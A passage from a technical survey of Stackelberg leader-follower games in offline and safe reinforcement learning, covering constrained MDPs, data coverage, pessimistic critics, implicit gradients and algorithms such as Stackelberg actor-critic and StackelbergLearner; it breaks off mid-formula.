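# Stackelberg (leader-follower) games for safe policy optimisation: policies trained against adversarially fitted critics and rewards, and what is guaranteed

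## Background: learning a policy from fixed data under a cost limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a sequence of decisions, guided by numerical rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, the program has only a fixed record of past decisions and their results, and it cannot try anything new. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, and limits how much of it the rule may incur. For example, a hospital might want to use years of treatment records to find a better dosing rule, but it must keep side effects down and cannot experiment on patients.

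Such a record contains few or no examples of some decisions, so an algorithm that searches for the rule with the best estimated performance tends to find one that exploits errors in its estimates of those decisions. One remedy treats the search as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower sees the commitment and responds optimally. The leader is the decision rule, and the follower is the estimate of the rule's value, cost or reward. This estimate takes the least favourable form that still fits the record.

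### Decisions, returns and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, a starting distribution $\rho$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. For the hospital, the state is the patient's current readings, the action is a dose and the reward measures improvement. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its discounted return is

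$$J_r(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The return $J_r$ is a weighted average of the rewards, in which later steps count for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to one, so $J_r$ lies between 0 and 1 like a single reward. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) includes this factor. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) and *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, omit it. All returns and bounds here use the scaled form.

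The value function $Q_r^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q_r^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big].$$

It does not carry the factor $1-\gamma$ and can reach $V_{\max}=1/(1-\gamma)$. A critic $f(s,a)$ is any function that estimates it. Writing $f(s,\pi)$ for the average of $f(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ chooses in $s$, the Bellman operator is

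$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s',\pi),$$

the immediate reward plus the critic's own discounted estimate at the next state. The true value function is the only function that this operator leaves unchanged. The difference $f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the Bellman error. Suppose a critic assigns 10 to an action whose reward is 1 and values the next state at 8. With $\gamma=0.9$ its Bellman error there is $10-(1+7.2)=1.8$.

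One more object records where a policy goes, its occupancy measure:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

If a run of the policy stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, the occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that it stops at state $s$ and action $a$. The return is the average reward under this distribution, $J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r]$. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) uses this identity to rewrite policy search as a linear programme over occupancy measures. The programme's Bellman flow constraint requires the weight on each state to equal the weight arriving there, from the start or from earlier steps.

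Occupancy also determines how far a critic misjudges a policy. Jiang and Xie prove that, for any critic $f$,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[f(s,\pi)]-J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f\big].$$

The left side is the amount by which the critic overstates the return of $\pi$. The right side is the Bellman error averaged over the places $\pi$ visits, but from a dataset we can estimate that error only in places some earlier policy visited. Much of offline theory deals with this mismatch.

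### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s,a)$, here between −1 and 1. The cost return $J_c(\pi)$ has the same formula as $J_r(\pi)$ with $c$ in place of $r$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le 0.$$

Setting the cost limit to zero loses no generality. For example, a hospital that tolerates an average toxicity of 0.1 can subtract 0.1 from the cost of every step, which is why costs can be negative.

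The constraint limits an average. If nine patients in ten suffer no toxicity and the tenth suffers the maximum, 1, at every step, the average is 0.1 and the policy satisfies the constraint. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that their guarantee also bounds expected accumulated cost, not the cost of every trajectory. Stricter constraints exist. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven formulations, including a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, a limit on expected cost at each step, and a cost limit that must hold with probability one. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a condition on individual states, $h(s)\le 0$, and contrasts it with "expectation-based" methods.

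A limit on expected cost can still guarantee a probabilistic limit, because the probability of at least one unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of unsafe states. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, over steps 0 to $T$. Without discounting, a total expected cost of at most zero then keeps the probability of any violation at or below $\delta$. With discounting, that probability can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$. Meeting the probabilistic limit does not guarantee meeting the expected one. For example, a policy that enters the unsafe region with probability $\delta/2$ and stays there for the whole episode meets the first but breaks the second by a wide margin.

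The expected form of the constraint remains popular because cost can then be treated mathematically like reward. The definitions above also apply to cost, giving a cost value function $Q_c^\pi$, a cost Bellman operator and a cost critic.

### Why untried actions look good

The offline learner has $N$ records $(s_i,a_i,r_i,c_i,s_i')$, each containing a state, the action taken there, the reward and cost, and the next state. The behaviour policy $\mu$ generated these records. The notation $\mu(s,a)$ also commonly denotes that policy's occupancy measure. The theory usually assumes that the records are independent draws from this measure, which is a simplification because real logs are trajectories.

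One can evaluate a new policy from such data without a critic by reweighting whole trajectories according to how likely the new policy is to produce them. The estimate is right on average, but its error can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. If $\mu$ chooses between two actions by a coin flip and the new policy is deterministic, only about one in a million 20-step trajectories matches the new policy. Critics avoid this problem by combining data from different trajectories that pass through the same states.

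They have their own failure mode, which Jiang and Xie illustrate with one state and three actions. In a version with invented numbers, the actions are treatments, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

| Treatment | Patients in the data | True recovery rate | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 to 0.82 |
| B | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.04 to 1.00 |
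| C | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

Choosing the treatment with the highest estimate means choosing B, at a loss of 0.50 relative to A. Each estimated rate would be correct on average over repeated datasets, but the highest of them would be too high on average. Taking the maximum favours estimates that happen to err upwards, and estimates based on few patients tend to have the largest errors. The problem is worse for a treatment that nobody in the data received, because its value is extrapolated from other treatments and no record corrects it. An online learner would try B, see that it does badly and revise the estimate.

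The error spreads over many steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, fits the critic to targets of the form $r+\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a')$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the maximum can select an action that the dataset never contains at $s'$. That action's inflated value then enters the target for the preceding state, and the error continues back through earlier states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts experiments from 2019 in which two standard algorithms, DDPG and SAC, learned only from a static dataset and did worse than the policy that had collected the data, even when that policy was only half trained.

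*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) distinguishes remedies that keep the policy close to the recorded actions from remedies that make the critic more conservative about actions the data doesn't support. The leader-follower approach began with the second kind.

### Data-consistent critics and pessimism

Pessimism means ranking options by the lowest value that the data allow. In the table the lower ends are 0.54, 0.04 and 0.61, so the pessimistic choice is C, at a loss of 0.05. A general bound stands behind this. Let $R(a)$ be the true mean reward of an action, $R^-(a)$ the lower end of its interval, $a^\star$ the best action and $\hat a$ the pessimistic choice. Provided the intervals hold, $R(\hat a)\ge R^-(\hat a)\ge R^-(a^\star)$, and therefore

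$$R(a^\star)-R(\hat a)\le R(a^\star)-R^-(a^\star).$$

Here the right side is $0.70-0.54=0.16$. The huge uncertainty about B does not enter it at all.

With more than one state, counting records no longer gives an interval for a policy's return, because the uncertainty depends on which states the policy visits, and so on unknown transition probabilities. The theory instead uses a set of data-consistent critics for $\pi$, which are those with a small Bellman error on the dataset. When the data leave actions untried, many critics are consistent, and they can differ widely on those actions. As long as the true value function is among them, the lowest return that any of them assigns to $\pi$ is a lower bound on $J_r(\pi)$, and a pessimistic learner picks the policy with the highest such bound. Higher cost is worse, so for cost a pessimistic learner uses the consistent critic that assigns the highest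 value.

### Coverage

How much the bound gives away depends on how well the data match the policy in question. The usual measure is a density ratio:

$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

If $C^\pi=10$, no state-action pair is more than ten times as common under $\pi$ as in the data. If $\pi$ ever visits a pair that is absent from the data, $C^\pi$ is infinite. Single-policy coverage requires $C^\pi$ to be finite for one comparison policy. All-policy coverage requires a bound on $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C^\pi$, where $\Pi$ is the class of candidate policies.

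The ratio enters the guarantees because the average size of the Bellman error under $d^\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ times its root-mean-square size under $\mu$. For a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ of critics that meets the conditions of the next subsection, Jiang and Xie derive an error in the estimated return of order

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. A hundredfold ratio thus demands a hundred times the data. A learner that maximises fitted values must have accurate estimates for every policy it might select, so its guarantee contains $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C^\pi$. A pessimistic learner's guarantee contains only the ratio of the policy with which one compares it. Wei and colleagues use a milder measure, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[(d^\pi/\mu)^2]}$, whose square never exceeds $C^\pi$ and which tolerates a large ratio in places that $\pi$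 seldom visits.

All-policy coverage is hard to achieve even when no action is dangerous. In a decision tree with two branches at each of 20 steps, for any behaviour policy, some path has a ratio of at least $2^{20}$, about a million.

Under a safety constraint, this condition requires data on the very actions the constraint is meant to limit, because the class $\Pi$ normally includes bad policies. If one of them spends half its occupancy on a particular overdose, keeping its ratio below 100 requires that overdose to make up at least 0.5% of the data, or 5,000 in a million recorded decisions. The same applies to every other dangerous action that some candidate policy favours. Wei and colleagues call the condition impossible to meet in safe offline learning, because someone would have to collect data from every dangerous state and action. Some datasets do contain unsafe trajectories, but they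 fall far short of covering all the dangerous states and actions. At the other extreme, *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies data with no unsafe samples, where the ratio is infinite for any policy that reaches an unsafe state. It uses a written description of the constraint to compensate for the missing samples.

### What the critic class must contain

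Coverage concerns the data. Two further conditions concern the class $\mathcal{F}$ from which the critic comes. Realisability says that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true value function of every candidate policy. Completeness says that applying the Bellman operator to any member of $\mathcal{F}$ gives another member. Cheng and colleagues need each only approximately. Write $\|g\|_{2,\nu}^2$ for the average of $g^2$ under a distribution $\nu$. For every $\pi\in\Pi$ they assume

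$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\max_{\nu}\|f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f\|_{2,\nu}^2\le\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}},\qquad \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\|g-\mathcal{T}^\pi f\|_{2,\mu}^2\le\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F},\mathcal{F}}\ \text{ for all } f\in\mathcal{F},$$

where $\nu$ ranges over the occupancy measures of candidate policies.

Completeness looks like a technicality until one tries to measure Bellman error from data. Each record supplies a target $y_i=r_i+\gamma f(s_i',\pi)$, which contains the luck of a single next state. The average of $(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i)^2$ therefore estimates the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. That variance depends on $f$, so minimising the sum can reward a critic for having steady targets instead of correct values. The standard correction subtracts the best fit that any member of the class achieves on the same targets:

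$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{D}}(f,\pi)=\frac1N\sum_i\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2-\min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1N\sum_i\big(g(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2.$$

It removes the variance only if some $g$ in the class is close to $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, which completeness ensures. Completeness is awkward in practice because enlarging $\mathcal{F}$ may break it, even though a larger class can only help realisability.

Realisability and coverage alone are not enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster et al., 2021) constructs problems that satisfy both but still require a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (2024) reports that, when completeness also holds, it is enough to have realisability for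 all policies and coverage of one, or realisability for one policy and coverage of all. The first combination is more attractive for safety problems because its stronger requirement is on the function class, not the data.

### The performance difference lemma

The proofs also need a way to compare two policies when the data come from only one of them. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, supplied it. For any policies $\pi$ and $\mu$,

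$$J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[Q_r^\mu(s,a)-Q_r^\mu(s,\mu)\big].$$

The bracket is the advantage of an action: how much better it is to take $a$ once and then follow $\mu$ than to follow $\mu$ throughout. Averaged over the places where $\pi$ goes, these one-step gains add up to the whole difference in return. The proof is a telescoping sum. With $V^\mu(s)=Q_r^\mu(s,\mu)$, along any trajectory with bounded values

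$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1})-V^\mu(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_t-V^\mu(s_0),$$

since every intermediate $V^\mu$ cancels. Taking expectations under $\pi$ and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives the lemma.

Exchanging the two policies and changing the sign yields the version that matters offline:

$$J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[Q_r^\pi(s,\pi)-Q_r^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

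The average is now over the data distribution, so we can estimate it directly from the dataset, and the only unknown is $Q_r^\pi$. The same identity holds for cost.

Jiang and Xie give a generalisation for an arbitrary critic $f$ and comparison policy $\pi'$:

$$J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\big[f(s,\pi')-f(s,\pi)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\big[\mathcal{T}^\pi f-f\big]+\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f\big].$$

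The last term is the critic's overstatement of the learned policy's return, and a pessimistic critic makes it zero or negative. The middle term involves only states and actions that the comparison policy visits, so single-policy coverage controls it. The rule for updating the policy must keep the first term small.

### The leader-follower form

A leader-follower game between a policy and a critic is one optimisation problem inside another, known as a bilevel problem:

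$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;U(\pi,f^\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f^\pi\in\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\,W(\pi,f).$$

The leader's payoff is $U$, and the follower minimises $W$. The superscript on $f^\pi$ shows that the follower chooses the critic in response to the policy, so the leader must take that response into account when choosing $\pi$. If $W=U$, this is an ordinary max-min problem. In the policy-critic game of Cheng and colleagues, $U$ is the data-averaged difference from the lemma with $f$ in place of $Q_r^\pi$, and $W$ is $U$ plus $\beta$ times the Bellman error, where $\beta\ge 0$ is a consistency weight.

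## Up to 2021: how leader-follower games entered reinforcement learning

### Von Stackelberg's firms and the value of commitment

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the original leader-follower model in 1934. Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make. The leader commits to a quantity, and the follower sees it before choosing its own. Suppose production is free and the price is $4000-q_1-q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the quantities of the leader and the follower. The follower's profit is $q_2(4000-q_1-q_2)$, so its best reply is $q_2=(4000-q_1)/2$. With this reply, the leader's profit becomes $q_1(4000-q_1)/2$, which is highest at $q_1=2000$. The follower then makes 1,000 units, and the leader earns 2 million while the follower earns 1 million.

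If the firms chose simultaneously, each would make about 1,333 units and earn about 1.78 million. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its own choice alone. The outcome where the leader makes 2,000 units and the follower makes 1,000 is not a Nash equilibrium, because the leader would do best by cutting its quantity to 1,500. The leader gains from moving first only because it cannot make that cut. A follower that expected the cut would make more than 1,000 units.

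*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows the same effect in a smaller game. The game appeared earlier in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), with each of the leader's payoffs one lower. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

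Top pays the leader more than Bottom whatever the follower does, so the leader chooses Top in simultaneous play. The follower's best response is Left, and the leader earns 2. Suppose instead that the leader commits to playing Top with probability $p$. The follower's expected payoff is $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so it plays Right when $p<1/2$, and the leader earns $4p+3(1-p)=3+p$. When $p>1/2$, the follower switches to Left and the leader earns only $1+p$. The leader's payoff rises towards 3.5 as $p$ approaches $1/2$ from below, then drops to about 1.5 just above it.

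A leader can capture some of this gain without randomising. Committing to Bottom already earns 3, as *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (2021) finds for the same payoffs, so Garrido-Merchán is mistaken in saying that a leader who cannot randomise captures none of it.

### What happens when the follower is indifferent

At exactly $p=1/2$ the follower is indifferent between the columns, but the leader's payoff depends on which one the follower plays. The optimistic, or strong, tie-breaking rule assumes that the follower picks the response the leader prefers, so the leader earns 3.5. The pessimistic, or weak, rule assumes that the follower picks the response worst for the leader, so the leader earns 1.5. Under the pessimistic rule, the leader can still earn 3.49 by playing $p=0.49$, and it can get as close to 3.5 as it likes, but no choice of $p$ reaches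 3.5. *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games* (2026) describes it as a known difficulty that pessimistic bilevel problems may have no solution even when the payoffs are continuous and the sets of choices are closed and bounded.

An older theorem shows that in finite games the leader's optimistic and pessimistic values coincide for almost all payoffs, so the choice of rule rarely affects the leader's value. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) builds on this theorem and proves that the recommended strategy is much more fragile than the value. If the best optimistic commitment involves randomising, then with probability one the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off.

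Ties are normal when the leader is a policy and the follower is a critic. If the follower only minimises Bellman error on the dataset, every critic that reaches the minimum is a best response. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization (2025)*, a set of lecture notes, describes the optimistic follower as "in some sense collaborative". A collaborative critic is unsuitable for offline learning because it would give each policy the highest value that fits the data. The pessimistic tie-breaking rule makes the learner pessimistic in the earlier sense, and Cheng and colleagues achieve a similar effect by including pessimism in the follower's objective.

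### When the game is a max-min problem

In a zero-sum game, the follower minimises the leader's objective. Every best response therefore gives the leader the same payoff, so it doesn't matter how the follower breaks ties. The leader's problem becomes $\max_\pi\min_f U(\pi,f)$.

The order of play can still matter. Suppose one player chooses $x$ and the other chooses $y$, both between 0 and 1, and the first player wants to maximise $(x-y)^2$ while the second wants to minimise it. If the maximiser goes first, the minimiser copies its number and the payoff is 0. If the minimiser goes first, its best choice is 1/2, and the maximiser answers with 0 or 1 and receives 1/4. The difference of 1/4 is the duality gap. The gap is always zero in finite games with randomised strategies, but nothing ensures this when both players are neural networks.

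The game is not zero-sum when the follower has its own objective. Von Stackelberg's follower maximises its own profit, and a critic that minimises only its prediction error ignores the policy's return. The policy-critic game with consistency weight $\beta>0$ lies between these cases and a zero-sum game, since its follower lowers the policy's score but incurs a penalty for every departure from the data.

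### The leader's total derivative

Nobody can solve the inner problem by hand when the policy and the critic are neural networks, so algorithms follow gradients. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $w$ the critic's. The leader maximises $U(\theta,w)$ and the follower minimises $W(\theta,w)$. If the best response $w^*(\theta)$ is unique near the current $\theta$, the follower's gradient is zero there:

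$$\nabla_w W(\theta,w^*(\theta))=0.$$

The equation holds for every nearby $\theta$, so we can differentiate it with respect to $\theta$ and solve for the follower's reaction:

$$\nabla^2_{w\theta}W+\nabla^2_{ww}W\,\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}=0,\qquad \frac{dw^*}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{ww}W\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{w\theta}W.$$

The chain rule then gives the leader's total derivative:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}U(\theta,w^*(\theta))=\nabla_\theta U-\big(\nabla^2_{w\theta}W\big)^{\top}\big(\nabla^2_{ww}W\big)^{-1}\nabla_w U.$$

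The ordinary gradient $\nabla_\theta U$ holds the follower fixed. The rest of the formula, the implicit term, measures how the follower's response changes with the policy and how that change affects the leader's payoff. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) built a learning rule on this formula, which requires the matrix $\nabla^2_{ww}W$ to be invertible.

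The implicit term vanishes if the follower's answer does not depend on $\theta$ or if $\nabla_w U=0$ at that answer. The second condition always holds in a zero-sum game, because $U$ and $W$ are then the same function and the follower's answer minimises it. If the follower has not finished optimising, the term may not vanish. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, the leader raises the product $xy$ and the follower lowers it, both starting at 0.5 with a step size of 0.1. After fifty simultaneous gradient steps, their distance from the solution at $(0,0)$ has grown from 0.707 to 0.907. When the leader anticipates one step of the follower, the distance falls to 0.502.

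### From generative models to learned dynamics

One way leader-follower games entered reinforcement learning was through generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (2016) formulated both GANs and actor-critic methods as bilevel problems. An actor-critic method improves a policy, the actor, using a critic's estimates, and keeps retraining the critic as the policy changes.

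Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to a learned model of the environment's dynamics. Their policy player maximises return inside the model, and their model player minimises prediction error on data that the policy collects. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the policy's shortfall from the best return available in the model and $\varepsilon_M$ the model's prediction error. In the scaled returns used here, their bound on the loss relative to an optimal policy $\pi^\star$ is of order

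$$\varepsilon_\pi+\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_M}}{1-\gamma}+D,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the states $\pi^\star$ visits in reality and those it visits in the model. Computation and data reduce $\varepsilon_\pi$ and $\varepsilon_M$. They need not reduce $D$, because the model learns from the current policy's data and may be wrong about places where only $\pi^\star$ goes. This is the coverage problem again, although an online learner can at least go and look.

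Either the policy or the model can lead. When the policy leads, the algorithm refits the model almost completely to the latest data, then changes the policy a little. When the model leads, the algorithm optimises the policy fully against the current model, then adjusts the model cautiously using all the data so far. Both versions drop the implicit term, so they keep only the order and relative speed of the updates from the Stackelberg structure.

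That was enough to help on four simulated robot tasks, including turning a pen in a robotic hand. Both versions learned quickly and steadily. Learning was slow when the two players took gradient steps simultaneously, and there was no consistent progress when both switched to their best responses at once. When the task changed during training, the better choice of leader depended on the change. The policy-led version recovered faster after a change in the length of the robot's forearm, because it discarded outdated data, while the model-led version recovered faster after a change in the goals, because its model was accurate over a wider area.

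The follower in this work helps the leader by predicting well. Rajeswaran and colleagues do, however, discuss the case where several models fit equally well, and they follow Fiez and colleagues in judging the leader by the model that is worst for it. They interpret the common practice of training against the least favourable model in a group as an approximation to this rule. Other researchers trained policies against an adversary that alters the dynamics directly.

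### Stackelberg actor-critic

Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021) restored the implicit term in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*. Their simplest example has one step and one number to choose, $\theta$, with reward $-\theta^2/5$. The critic estimates this reward as $w\theta$ and minimises the squared error at the current $\theta$, so its best response is $w=-\theta/5$. The ordinary gradient of $w\theta$ with respect to $\theta$ is $w=-\theta/5$, which is half the true reward gradient of $-2\theta/5$. The implicit term supplies the other half. In their simulation, the ordinary updates circled the solution at $(0,0)$ many times before settling, while the Stackelberg updates went to it directly.

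*Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (2021) explains what the implicit term corrects in problems with many steps. If the leader's payoff is the critic's estimate at the starting state, the ordinary gradient counts only the effect of changing the policy's first action, because it treats the critic's values for everything later as fixed. The implicit term adds the effect of changing later actions. If the critic has a separate entry for every state and action and is fitted on the current policy's own occupancy, the total derivative equals the exact gradient of the return.

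For real critics, the inverse of $\nabla^2_{ww}W$ can be very unstable, so Zheng and colleagues add a multiple of the identity matrix, $\eta I$, before inverting. When $\eta$ is large, the update is close to the ordinary gradient. On standard simulated control tasks, their methods with the actor as leader matched or beat the usual versions. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, their method with one critic update per policy update beat the ordinary method with 80. The gains were small for soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards randomness in the policy and so already tends to avoid cycling. Results were worse with the critic as leader.

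In *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) call the earlier Stackelberg actor-critic methods largely unstable and attribute this to the iterative procedure that approximates the inverse. Their algorithm uses a low-rank approximation instead, and it matched or outperformed PPO, a standard method. The case for the implicit term therefore depends heavily on how one computes it.

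### What local convergence leaves open

Zheng and colleagues prove that their updates converge with probability one to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, provided a stable one exists and training starts close enough to it. At such a point the leader's total derivative is zero and its payoff curves downwards in every direction, while the follower's gradient is zero and its loss curves upwards. The theorem assumes smooth gradients, noise that averages to zero, and a policy step size that shrinks relative to the critic's. The theorem gives no bound on how close the start must be or how long convergence takes. It also does not cover the one-step example, because the critic's second derivative there is $2\theta^2$, which is zero at the solution.

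Convergence of this kind guarantees little about return. Suppose a driving policy that stays parked earns 0.2, every small change to it earns less, and competent driving earns 0.9. Parking can then be a stable equilibrium, and a run that ends there satisfies the theorem. The equilibrium payoff is also only the critic's estimate, which can be far too high in offline learning.

It does not address safety. Neither player's objective includes a cost, so the equilibrium policy may have $J_c(\pi)>0$, and so may every policy before it. Adding a penalty for estimated cost would not be enough, because a critic can underestimate cost as easily as it can overestimate reward. A useful guarantee has to compare the learned policy's true return with that of a reference policy, and its true cost with the limit, after $N$ records.

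### The total derivative on offline data

Zhou and Qu (2023), in *Stackelberg Batch Policy Learning*, brought the 2021 learning rule to fixed datasets, with a follower that is pessimistic by design. Their algorithm, StackelbergLearner, handles reward only. With starting state $s_0$ and returns in the scaled form, the two objectives are

$$U(\pi,f)=(1-\gamma)f(s_0,\pi),\qquad W(\pi,f)=U(\pi,f)+\beta\sup_{\tau\in\Omega}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\tau(s,a)\,(r+\gamma f(s',\pi)-f(s,a))\big]\Big)^2.$$

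The follower minimises the policy's estimated value plus a penalty for Bellman error. The weights $\tau$ are chosen from a class $\Omega$ to make that penalty as large as possible. If $\tau$ equals the density ratio $d^\pi/\mu$, the expectation is exactly the amount by which the critic understates the policy's return. The error is averaged before it is squared, so the variance of the next state does not bias the estimate, and completeness is unnecessary. Zhou and Qu say that realisability suffices. But the penalty detects an error only if $\Omega$ contains a weight under which the average error is nonzero, so the choice of $\Omega$ partly replaces the completeness assumption.

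The leader's payoff leaves out the penalty, so the game is not zero-sum. $\nabla_w U$ is therefore generally nonzero at the follower's response, and the implicit term remains. If the leader's payoff included the penalty, the game would be max-min, and the implicit term would vanish when the follower was fully optimised.

Averaged over five runs, StackelbergLearner scored best on 10 of 15 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. On a dataset recorded while a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop, it scored 104.0, against 89.5 for the best competitor. Making the penalty very weak lowered performance late in training. This ablation kept the implicit term, so it does not show how much the total derivative contributed.

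Zhou and Qu prove local convergence much as Zheng and colleagues do, and they also bound the true return. The shortfall in return against any comparison policy that the data cover shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$ when the critic class is realisable, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The same rate holds against the behaviour policy. These results require $\beta$ to grow like $N^{2/3}$. Another bound does not require coverage, but it includes a term for states and actions absent from the data, which more records from the same policy do not reduce.

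The bounds on return apply to a policy that solves the game exactly, but the convergence theorem guarantees only a local equilibrium. The paper does not show that the bounds apply to the policy that the gradient updates find. Cheng and colleagues had avoided this gap in 2022 by replacing the total derivative with a policy update whose average shortfall they could bound.

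## 2021 to 2022: the critic as follower

The policy-critic game of Cheng and colleagues (2022) grew out of a max-min problem in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which set the policy against the data-consistent critic that gives it the lowest return. In the 2022 game, the critic instead minimises the policy's gain over the behaviour policy. With that change, and under two assumptions that can fail, the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy for every consistency weight $\beta\ge 0$.

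### The lowest return that fits the data

In the notation used so far, the problem of 2021 is

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}[f(s,\pi)],\qquad \mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal F:\mathcal E_{\mathcal D}(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The version space $\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}$ contains the critics whose estimated Bellman error for $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The inner minimum is the pessimistic lower bound on $J_r(\pi)$.

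Many earlier methods were pessimistic about each state and action separately, which can be far too cautious. Suppose an episode starts in one of two equally likely states, and every consistent critic values them at $0.5+t$ and $0.5-t$, for some $t$ between $-0.3$ and $0.3$. Taking the lowest value in each state gives 0.2 for both, which puts the policy's value at 0.2. But no single consistent critic assigns 0.2 to both states, and every one gives an average of 0.5. Xie and colleagues minimise once over whole critics, so their bound is 0.5.

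The argument about the three treatments applies to sets of critics as well as intervals. The learned policy's return falls short of that of any comparison policy $\pi'$ by at most the difference between the highest and lowest returns that consistent critics assign to $\pi'$. This difference is small when the data cover $\pi'$. The data always cover the behaviour policy $\mu$, so with enough data the learned policy performs at least nearly as well as $\mu$.

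Jiang and Xie point out that realisability of the function class is enough to make the lower bounds valid. Completeness matters only for the comparison policy, because only its bound has to be tight.

All of this depends on $\varepsilon$. If it is too small, the set may exclude the true value function and the bound fails. If it is very large, every critic qualifies and every policy has a lower bound of zero. The theory sets

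$$\varepsilon=\frac{139\,V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{N}+39\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F},$$

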